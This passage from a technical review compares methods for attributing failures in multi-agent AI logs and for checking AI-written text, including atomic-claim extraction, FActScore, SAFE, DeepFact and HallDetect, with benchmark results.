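Reading the whole log worked well for identifying the agent at fault but was the worst method for finding the exact step. The whole log shows how the run ended, which mistakes the agents repaired and whose work the final answer relied on. That can be enough to identify the agent but not the step, because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right. A model that reads step by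 step judges each action against everything before it, so it is less likely to confuse neighbouring steps, but the log up to that point doesn't show which errors will matter later.

The last column complicates this explanation. In roughly 30% of the logs, the model reading the whole log picked a step directly next to the right one. If these near misses count as correct, the three methods are only a few points apart. The model may have chosen the message just before or after the error, or it may have miscounted the steps. Deng and colleagues converted all answers to the dataset's numbering, which should rule out a shift in the numbering but not miscounting by the model.

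Zhang and colleagues also tested five existing methods, including all three above, on Who&When using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the logs. Whole-log reading scored about twice as high as in the test by Deng and colleagues and was at most six points behind binary search. Such a large difference on the same logs suggests that the details of the prompts matter a lot, so the clear win for binary search may not hold elsewhere.

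### Longer logs and fuller records

Binary search came last on the much longer logs that Zhang and colleagues collected. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact faulty step. The last column is for RCTA, Zhang and colleagues' own method, which reads the log in segments.

| Steps in the log | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 34.8% |
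| 64–129 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| All logs | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 24.1% |

The longer logs also come from different kinds of task, so length may not explain the whole decline. But all three simple methods nearly always failed on logs of more than 130 steps. Even naming the agent at fault was hard. Whole-log reading named the right agent in 26.2% of cases, while always choosing the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have been right in 40.3%.

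A stronger model improved the results, but no method was clearly best. On a sample of 200 of these logs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17.0% with whole-log reading, 15.5% with binary search and 13.0% with step-by-step reading. The best and worst methods differed by eight logs.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that log length reduces a model's accuracy less when the model judges individual steps than when it has to find the first error. On the longest quarter of the logs, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on individual steps, depending on the model, and by 11 to 22 points on the first error.

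Accuracy also depends on what the log records. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not its inputs, meaning the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the log. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 logs of failed runs that include the inputs. When the model also knew the correct answer to the task, whole-log reading found the exact faulty step in 28.1% of these logs, step-by-step reading in 16.7% and binary search in 12.9%. Without the inputs, whole-log reading fell to about 18%. An agent that could look up parts of the log as needed reached 30.3%, and 33.3% when it could also rerun the system to test its guesses.

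Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed logs. Its makers replayed the start of a successful run and then inserted an error. On a sample of 300 logs, Deng and colleagues found that all three methods located the exact step 64% to 72% of the time. These logs average fewer than eight steps, and some contain a pattern that reveals the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in the logs from one of the agent systems, the agent's reasoning stops after the inserted error, so picking the last step that contains any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

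### How well people agree

Locating the decisive error is also hard for people. Zhang and colleagues had computer science students annotate their logs, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes each. When two students annotated the same log independently, they named the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, so a model could match the final labels more than 40% of the time, but some of its apparent mistakes are probably defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows more than one step in a log to count as a cause of the failure.

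The two benchmarks also define the faulty step differently, so their scores measure somewhat different skills. Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure became inevitable. If the checker in the heat pump log was responsible for confirming the delivery date, they would blame step 15, because the team could still have recovered until then. Zhang and colleagues would blame step 4 regardless, since a missed check doesn't introduce an error.

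### Reading segments alongside summaries of the rest

The best results in 2026 come from systems that split the log but give the model some information about the other parts. In Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, a model reads one segment in full, with short summaries of all the others. Where possible, DeFA keeps a tool call and its result in the same segment. For each segment, the model lists suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and which later steps used it. A final model call then compares the suspicious steps, using their full text, the links between them and the summaries.

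This suits the heat pump log because, while reading steps 1 to 10 in full, the model would also have a summary showing that the delivery was confirmed for 3 September, provided the summary kept the date.

With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of the Who&When logs. Without splitting, the same system found it in 44.6%, or 15 fewer of the 184 logs. The links between steps mattered more, since accuracy fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed them from the final call but kept all the same steps. In one log, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent leaves one film out of a comparison at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The model can spot the omission only by comparing step 16 with the ranking from step 12, and the link prompts it to do so.

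Much of the remaining loss occurs in the final call. The model considered the correct step in 83.2% of the logs, so in about 30% of all logs it considered the correct step but picked another. Xu and colleagues would count much of this as merging loss. DeFA also did poorly on long logs, with an accuracy of only 17.2% on those of 33 to 130 steps.

RCTA, the method in the last column of the table by log length, works similarly. It summarizes segments of up to 80 steps, uses the summaries to find suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It then adds earlier instructions between agents, so that the final model call can judge whether an agent made the mistake itself or was told to make it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, RCTA found the exact step in 30.0% of the 200 sampled logs, compared with 17.0% for whole-log reading.

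Neither comparison shows how much of the advantage comes from splitting alone. DeFA used about nine calls per log, while whole-log reading used one, and Zhang and colleagues say they didn't match the methods for cost. Results also vary between runs. RCTA scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3% in three runs on the same 30 logs.

Another option is to leave the log whole and ask about every step in one prompt. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on logs from a simulated customer support desk, some with a fault planted in one step. The model had to detect whether a run contained a fault, but not locate it. Mohammadi measured how much more often the model flagged faulty runs than the clean runs they came from. For faults that left the final reply unchanged, the difference was 69 percentage points when the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, and 100 points when the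 prompt told it to check each step. The faults were simple and there was only one per run, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well this would work on logs with hundreds of steps.

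## Extracting atomic claims and judging each one

Prose isn't divided into claims the way an agent's log is divided into steps. A sentence can contain several claims or none, and its meaning may depend on the sentences around it. Before a system can judge claims one at a time, a model has to write them out, and that model can make mistakes.

### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

Suppose the heat pump report, written in 2026, contains this paragraph:

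> Nordpump is an inspiring company. Founded in 2009, it doubled its Norwegian sales last year. If electricity costs at least 1 krone per kilowatt-hour, its largest pump pays for itself within eight years.

A typical pipeline handles it in five stages:

1. **Select.** A model drops the first sentence, because nobody can check whether a company is inspiring.
2. **Split.** It divides the rest into three claims, about the founding date, the sales and the pump. The condition about electricity prices stays attached to the claim about the pump.
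3. **Decontextualize.** "It doubled its Norwegian sales last year" becomes "Nordpump doubled its Norwegian sales in 2025."
4. **Judge.** Another model call compares each claim with a source, such as the company's accounts. The accounts show that sales rose by 60%, so the judge marks that claim as unsupported and accepts the other two.
5. **Aggregate.** The system combines the verdicts into a result for the paragraph.

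The best-known early version is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies written by language models. It breaks a biography into atomic facts and has a model judge each one with the help of Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all extracted claims}}$$

The Nordpump paragraph scores 2/3, or 67%. The score measures only precision, so a biography that omits most of a person's life can still score 100%.

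The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text. If it split the founding date into three claims ("Nordpump is a company", "Nordpump has a founding date" and "Nordpump was founded in 2009"), the same paragraph would score 4/5, or 80%. There is no agreed number of claims in a sentence. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more.

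The list of unsupported claims is more useful than the score to someone correcting a report, because a report with 2,000 claims would score 99% even if 20 of them were false.

### What can go wrong before any judging

The judge sees only the extracted claims, so it can't notice that they differ from the text. Several kinds of damage are possible:

- **Claims left out.** Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, give the example of a text claiming that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The extracted claims included "Other countries have proved something" but not that the regulator was wrong.
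- **Invented claims.** From Nordpump's Norwegian sales, a model might infer that the company is Norwegian. If it is Swedish, the reviewer will report an error that the text doesn't contain.
- **Silent corrections.** Another of Hu and colleagues' inputs said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extracted claims said that they did not. Those claims are true, so a judge would accept them and the error would disappear.
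- **Lost references.** A sentence about the cause of tuberculosis became "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't say which bacterium.
- **Lost qualifiers.** "The pump cuts heating bills by up to 40% in well-insulated houses" might become "The pump cuts heating bills by 40%."
- **Broken conditionals.** The sentence about Nordpump's largest pump might become "Electricity costs at least 1 krone per kilowatt-hour" and "The pump pays for itself within eight years." The report asserts neither.

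Splitting a true sentence can produce a false claim. The Arctic Ocean is surrounded by North America, Europe and Asia together, but Hu and colleagues warn against a split that includes the claim that it is surrounded by the land masses of North America.

Small error rates add up over a long text. If a model extracts each claim faithfully 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that 100 claims all survive intact is

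$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

Failures probably aren't independent, since one misread pronoun can spoil several claims in a row. Either way, the expected share of damaged claims is 1 in 100, or about 20 in a report with 2,000 claims.

Real error rates may well be higher, though many of the errors do little harm. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) identifies lost references as the main bottleneck, because a claim with an unresolved pronoun can look like a contradiction. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. Eleven segments (9%) had problems, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splitting, but none had invented or missing claims. Correcting the eleven changed their scores by 0.07 on average.

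Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes automatic checks on the extraction itself. One model estimates whether the claims together cover the original text, and another whether the text supports each claim. A third measure, semantic entropy, groups claims that overlap in meaning and calculates

$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in group $C$. Four distinct claims score log 4, while four versions of the same claim score 0. All three measures are necessary, because a model that simply returned the original text would do perfectly on the first two.

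Huang's checking model was right 99% of the time on its own test data, but this test was fairly easy. Huang made the unfaithful examples by pairing a text with claims from elsewhere, which are easier to recognize than a claim with one corrected date. On two standard collections of sentence pairs, the model was right only 83% and 72% of the time, well below general-purpose models.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion to guarantee that splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth.

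### When splitting raised or lowered accuracy

To test whether splitting is worthwhile, Hu and colleagues compared judging a text whole with splitting it first, using three splitting methods. FActScore aims for the smallest possible facts, VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, and Wice produced an intermediate number of claims on most of the tests. GPT-4o-mini did the splitting in the main experiments.

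The texts came from four collections: single claims from Wikipedia (WICE), political claims, short ChatGPT answers (FELM) and longer Bing Chat answers, which averaged 352 tokens. For each text or claim, the system fetched Wikipedia articles or Google results as evidence. One of three judges then scored how well the evidence supported the text or claim. AlignScore was the weakest judge, MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model built for fact-checking, was in between, and GPT-4o-mini was the strongest.

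Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and harm strong ones. For example, on the Wikipedia claims, FActScore splitting raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered MiniCheck's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts the judge accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

On longer texts, the results look different to someone searching for errors. Hu and colleagues also report F1, which rose sharply for MiniCheck on the ChatGPT answers after splitting. But their F1 appears to measure how well a judge identifies supported texts, and a reviewer cares more about the unsupported ones. The table shows results for supported and unsupported texts separately. The paper doesn't report the share of unsupported texts rejected, but it can be calculated from the published recall and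 balanced accuracy.

| Texts and judge | Splitting method | Unsupported texts rejected | Supported texts accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | None | 75% | 38% | 57% |
| | VeriScore | 41% | 77% | 59% |
| | FActScore | 32% | 81% | 56% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | None | 52% | 79% | 65% |
| | VeriScore | 66% | 69% | 67% |
| | FActScore | 68% | 47% | 58% |
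| Bing Chat answers, MiniCheck | None | 81% | 23% | 52% |
| | VeriScore | 39% | 75% | 57% |
| | FActScore | 14% | 87% | 51% |
| Bing Chat answers, GPT-4o-mini | None | 26% | 84% | 55% |
| | VeriScore | 57% | 51% | 54% |
| | FActScore | 82% | 17% | 50% |

Splitting made MiniCheck much more lenient and GPT-4o-mini much stricter. On the Bing Chat answers, it hardly improved either judge's ability to tell good texts from bad, and neither was ever much better than guessing.

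The aggregation rule could explain why the two judges moved in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, which run from 0 to 1, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Suppose a judge gives one false claim a score of 0.1 and every true claim 0.9. A text with ten claims then gets exactly 0.5 and fails, but a text with eleven passes. FActScore extracted about 58 claims per Bing Chat answer, so an answer that long could easily pass despite one low score. If the judge gives the false claim 0.01 instead, the text fails even with 58 claims. GPT-4o-mini's scores probably lie closer to 0 and 1 than MiniCheck's, so its rejections would lower the mean more.

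The experiment therefore tests splitting and averaging together. A reviewer that listed every unsupported claim wouldn't lose errors in an average, but it would report every claim it wrongly judged unsupported.

### Simple texts, complex texts and a trade-off

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. A judge is more accurate on simple claims, but every additional claim brings another search that can return misleading evidence, and the splitting itself adds mistakes. Let $A(k)$ be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for the extracted claims. Let $e_r$ be the error rate from a single search and $E$ the combined error rate from splitting and all the searches. Splitting helps when

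$$A(k_d)(1-E) > A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

In an invented example, $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 20%. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on single claims improves overall from 57% to 64%. A strong judge whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% drops overall from 81% to 72%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error rates, so the formula is a plausible but untested explanation of their results.

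They did test whether complexity matters. When they added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on undivided texts dropped from 80.0% to 55.5%. Splitting these longer texts raised balanced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the method, instead of lowering it. But they kept the original labels, so a text could count as supported even if one of the added sentences was false, which may account for some of the drop. When they cut the ChatGPT answers into shorter claims, splitting those claims again lowered balanced accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

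In a more detailed test, they built texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o divide each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell to 0.62 with nine. At every length, F1 was highest with no more claims than sentences, which is evidence against splitting as finely as FActScore does.

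The kinds of mistake also differed between methods. Hu and colleagues sorted them into missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. They had GPT-4o label the extracted claims, and people agreed with its labels 83% of the time in a check of 100 cases. FActScore was more likely to split claims excessively, while VeriScore was more likely to leave out context.

Judging was more accurate when GPT-4o first found and repaired these mistakes. On the ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore splitting and from 67.3% to 68.3% for VeriScore. GPT-4o could also leave a text undivided during the repair step. Judging the undivided answers gave 65.3%, so splitting with repairs was only two or three points better.

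### Copying claims word for word

HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues describe, tries to prevent silent corrections by prompting the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong. A small classifier then compares each claim with each passage in a source document, estimating the probability that the passage supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it.

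HallDetect runs this classifier on the whole source, then on halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. The score of a claim $c$ is

$$\max_k P(\text{support}\mid k,c)-\max_k P(\text{contradiction}\mid k,c)$$

where $k$ ranges over all these passages. In the developers' illustration, a news story says that Mayor Ortiz expects a rail extension to shorten commutes, and a summary says that she opposed it. The best support for that claim is 0.18 and the strongest contradiction 0.86, so it scores −0.68. One claim with a score of zero or less is enough to flag the entire summary, and HallDetect shows which claim and passage were responsible.

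When the same classifier compared each whole news summary with the full article, it found 52% of the faulty summaries, with a precision of 83%. HallDetect found 96% to 100% of them, depending on which model extracted the claims, but its precision was only 58% to 64%. On summaries of dialogues, about four in five of HallDetect's flags were false alarms.

Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show whether splitting the summary or dividing the source caused the improvement. Flagging a summary because of one bad claim must also have raised recall and lowered precision. The copying instruction is a sensible idea, but they didn't measure its benefit separately.

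Copying also conflicts with decontextualization. The prompt requires standalone sentences that reproduce the text exactly, but "it doubled its Norwegian sales" can't stand alone unless "it" is replaced. A possible compromise is to store the original wording next to the rewritten claim, so that the judge can see both.

The system isn't ready for long documents because it extracts at most ten claims from each text. A forty-page report would need hundreds of extractions, and each could separate a pronoun from the name it stands for.

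### Training the model that splits

Another approach is to train the extractor on the judge's results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that judges work best with claims of a particular size, and that FActScore's method doesn't always produce claims of that size. Its system, DyDecomp, learns when to split a claim further, based on how confident the judge is.

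Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to extract claims from each sentence in four steps. The model finds the verifiable part, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies relationships such as causes, comparisons and negations, and then writes the claims. Identifying the relationships first should help the claims keep words like "because" and "not".

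The model first learned from about 13,700 examples written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led the judge, MiniCheck, to the right verdict, and for claims that met a checklist of qualities such as keeping necessary qualifiers.

| Extractor | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 64.3% |
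| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Four-step prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Four-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, untrained | 8.7 | 70.5% |
| Four-step prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 8.1 | 71.4% |

These are averages over six test sets. Training added about three points and made the small model slightly better than a model fifty times its size. The advantage over the VeriScore prompt is less than two points, and VeriScore did better on the ChatGPT answers. DyDecomp used a different judge, so its low score may not be entirely due to how it splits.

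F1 is a poor guide here, though the paper's headline result is an F1 of 71.75%. On the Bing Chat answers, DyDecomp had the highest F1 of any method even though it identified only 8% of the unsupported answers, compared with 50% for the trained extractor.

When Magomere and colleagues trained the untrained model without the checklist, rewarding it only for formatting and the judge's verdicts, it learned to write fewer, larger claims and did worse on the ChatGPT answers, which came from outside the training data. An extractor trained only on one judge's verdicts can adapt to that judge's tendencies and extract claims less faithfully.

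Three of the researchers also rated claims without knowing which method had produced them. The FActScore claims covered the text well but overlapped heavily and included trivial ones, such as a statement that a certain date is a date. The trained model did well on all five qualities they rated, including completeness and clarity. But it works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on each side, so it can't resolve a reference to something three pages earlier.

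### Extracting the next claim after judging the last

Some references can't be resolved from the text at all. *Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim about a Catalan football club that trains at the Ciutat Esportiva Joan Gamper. According to the claim, an ambassador of "that football club" starred in the film *Kickboxer: Retaliation* and won two major football awards. The club is never named, so ordinary decontextualization can't fill in the name.

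Their system extracts one claim, judges it, and uses the result to write the next. For example, it first checks that a Catalan club trains at the site. The judge confirms this and identifies the club as FC Barcelona. The extractor can then write the second claim as "There is an ambassador of FC Barcelona who starred in Kickboxer: Retaliation." The system repeats this process until the claims cover the whole text.

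The extractor writes each new claim using the original text and all the earlier claims, along with their verdicts and the judge's explanations, so the system can't check a text's claims in parallel. A wrong verdict can also make later claims wrong. If the judge had named another club, the second claim would be about that club, and the system might report an error that the text doesn't contain.

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to extract claims and to judge them. On RAWFC, a collection of claims with three possible verdicts, their system had an F1 of 60.2%, compared with 57.3% for the best earlier method and 48.5% for GPT-3.5 when asked directly about the whole claim. On LIAR, which has six degrees of truthfulness, their system had an F1 of 43.9%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method and 27.0% for GPT-3.5 asked directly.

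The large gap between the system and direct questioning reflects more than iterative extraction, because the system also searches for evidence, ranks it with a specially trained model and shows GPT-3.5 a similar solved example for each claim. The gain of two to three points over the best earlier method is a fairer indication of what the complete system adds.

### Comparison with a strong model on the undivided text

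No study has shown that any of the three repairs beats a strong model judging the undivided text. Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect only with methods that run on similar hardware, including models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compressed to save memory. They claim no advantage over larger models. Magomere and colleagues compared extractors but gave no result for undivided text. Zheng and colleagues included an undivided version, but with GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2025.

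Hu and colleagues used the same collections of ChatGPT and Bing Chat answers, so their results allow a rough comparison with the trained extractor. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 56.4% with the trained extractor and 56.8% without any splitting. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger judge, reached 65.3% on the undivided answers. On the Bing Chat answers, the trained extractor was slightly ahead at 55.5%, compared with 52.2% for MiniCheck and 54.6% for GPT-4o-mini on undivided text. Each team ran its own web searches, so small differences mean little, but on the shorter ChatGPT answers, a better judge seems to have mattered more than a better split.

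*MiniCheck* (2024) reports the most direct test of splitting with a model that was strong for its time. Splitting sentences into two to four claims each barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized models. It also cost two to four times as much, so the researchers advised against it until it clearly improved accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each claim came with its own matching evidence.

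These tests used short texts, which a judge can easily read all at once, so they don't show whether a current model would find more errors in a forty-page report by judging 2,000 extracted claims or by reading the whole report. They also mostly score one verdict per text, although a list of claims is useful mainly because it shows where the error is. HallDetect produces such a list, but its test data had no labels for individual claims, so Oukelmoun and colleagues couldn't measure how often it flagged a bad summary because of a sentence that was actually correct.

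## Checking claims against retrieved sources

In retrieval-assisted checking, the model that judges a claim compares it with passages retrieved from sources. The model doesn't have to know the subject, and it may need to read only a page or two of a 300-page annual report.

Some errors are easy to spot with the cited source open. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that gives February 2024 as the date the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon. The government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. Few people or models would remember that date without the page.

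Retrieval helps less when the model has already learned the relevant facts in training. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system for checking spoken legal and clinical claims. On 141 test claims, the system made 5 serious errors, such as calling a true claim false. Without retrieval, the same model made 20 such errors, and its accuracy was 20.6 points lower, because it was often confidently wrong about state traffic law. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, *ContextClaim* (2026) found that retrieved context raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 88.7% to 89.3%, presumably because GPT-4o had learned much of Wikipedia in training.

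### How SAFE checks a claim

Wei and colleagues introduced the best-known early system, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). After extracting atomic claims from a long answer, SAFE takes each one through four steps:

1. **Revise.** A model decontextualizes the claim. "Taylor Hackford directed the film" becomes "Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*."
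2. **Judge relevance.** The model drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
3. **Search.** The model writes a Google query and collects the results. By default, it does this five times.
4. **Decide.** The model judges whether the results support the claim.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE with human judgments of 786 claims from AI-written biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged each claim. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of the claims, compared with 70.0% for FActScore, which uses a single Wikipedia page. SAFE took about 29 minutes and \$0.49 per biography.

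Much of that effort seems unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues' own system checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that the Wikipedia page doesn't support. It agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the claims and cost \$0.07 per biography. SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and the extra material sometimes misled the model.

*FIRE* (2024) presents a system that searches again only when it isn't confident enough to give a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini, checking 559 claims cost \$0.34, compared with \$3.36 for SAFE. With GPT-4o, the two systems' F1 scores on false claims were within 0.03 of each other on all three test sets. When GPT-4o answered without searching, its F1 was clearly lower on only one of the three.

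### Scoring long answers with F1@K

Because precision ignores what an answer leaves out, Wei and colleagues scored answers with F1@K, which also rewards the number of supported claims, up to a target $K$. If an answer has $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims, then

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N}\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is zero if no claim is supported. An answer with 80 supported and 20 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.8. If $K$ is 64, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.89. If $K$ is 178, its recall is 0.45 and its score drops to 0.58.

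The choice of $K$ matters just as much for real models. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% at $K = 64$ and 66.4% at $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5% at $K = 64$, presumably because it wrote shorter answers.

Recall here measures how much supported information the answer contains, not how many errors a reviewer found, so F1@K is a way to grade writers and doesn't show how good a reviewer is. An answer can also reach full recall with trivia while omitting the most important fact.

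### Checking research reports written by agents

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. An AI reviewer can check each claim against its citation, but many claims have no citation of their own because the relevant one appears several sentences earlier. *DEER* (2025) assigns earlier citations to such claims. A claim that matches its citation can still be wrong, because the source may be outdated or disputed.

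*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that searches beyond the report's own citations. It checks one sentence at a time but reads the whole report for context. For each sentence, it writes up to five search queries, summarizes the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can run a second round before giving a verdict.

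In one test, researchers had PhD-level specialists check sentences from AI-written reports on questions in their own fields. The correct verdict was known for 143 of the sentences, including 120 that the researchers had deliberately made false. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and reasoning.

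The table compares several checkers with the specialists' final labels on 621 sentences, including the 143. Every checker except the one in the last row uses GPT-4.1. The first column of percentages can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Unsupported sentences rejected | Supported sentences accepted | Accuracy | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 80% | 41% | 55.9% | Negligible |
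| GPT-Researcher | 22% | 99% | 69.1% | \$0.18 |
| DeepFact, one sentence at a time | 76% | 88% | 83.4% | \$1.16 |
| DeepFact, groups of five | 62% | 88% | 77.9% | \$0.30 |
| DeepFact, groups of ten | 56% | 89% | 76.3% | \$0.21 |
| DeepFact with GPT-5, one sentence at a time | 80% | 92% | 87.2% | Not reported |

SAFE rejected as many unsupported sentences as the best system, but it also rejected most of the supported ones. Its accuracy was lower than the roughly 60% a checker would get by accepting everything. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, accepted nearly everything, often because it had found a source on the same topic.

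Checking related sentences in groups saves money because the sentences can share sources. Checking 300 sentences would cost about \$350 one at a time, or \$63 in groups of ten. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality from grouping as small, but nearly all of it falls on the unsupported sentences, which are the ones a reviewer is looking for. Domhan and Zhu saw a similar effect with longer translations.

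The labels may favour DeepFact, because the specialists revised them after seeing its verdicts. But the specialists didn't simply defer to the AI checkers. On the sentences with known answers, specialists who were right and then saw a wrong AI verdict kept their answer about five times out of six.

Huang and colleagues also tried DeepFact on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, where it disagreed with the existing labels on 29 of 188 claims. They found that in 12 of these cases the evidence supplied with the label didn't justify the label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, siding with DeepFact in 4 and with the original label in 6. DeepFact's measured accuracy of 84.6% is therefore probably too low, although their corrected estimate of 94.7% relies on extrapolating from those 10 cases.

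### When the right page isn't found

Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but FActScore marks it as unsupported because it checks only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, and the director's name is on the film's page.

Searches miss useful pages fairly often. *SciClaims* (2025), which checks biomedical claims, found at least one relevant document in 75% of cases when it fetched five per claim. When a search finds nothing relevant, the checker should answer that it doesn't have enough information. If it treats missing evidence as evidence of an error, any failed search can become a false alarm. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason why checkers that read only search snippets rejected so many supported sentences.

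A fact-checking system can reach a wrong verdict even when its search finds the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the verdict. They used Qwen 3.5, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and first gave it small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The system made 62 errors on claims for which the collections held evidence, and in 56 of these cases the model had received all of that evidence. For example, it had a sentence showing that a claim about Labor Day was false and said so in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" as its verdict.

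The search mattered more when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small Wikipedia collections with 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. A single search delivered complete evidence for 109 of 128 claims. An agent that could choose its own searches used eight to nine model calls per claim but delivered complete evidence for only 85. It found complete evidence for 98 but dropped some of it when choosing which passages to keep.

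### When the page found is wrong

One AI-written report in the test by Huang and colleagues claimed that researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. DeepFact accepted this because it found a 2025 paper that clearly described an earlier study that way, but the paper was mistaken. The earlier study had used existing language models as judges.

Finding more documents doesn't help if they copy one another. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a case in which several documents repeated the same false claim. A checker could mistake their agreement for confirmation unless it worked out whether they had independent evidence.

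Pages can also become outdated. One SciFact claim is that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The label is based on a study that found no increase, but later research with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

A page can also be accurate and on the right subject but not settle the claim, and a model can easily mistake such a page for evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 Wikipedia claims labelled as having too little evidence for a verdict. With the small collections, which often contained nothing on the subject, the model gave that answer for 49 of them. With all of Wikipedia, it did so for only 14 and nearly always declared the others true or false. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the full Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed.

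### When the page supports the words but not the meaning

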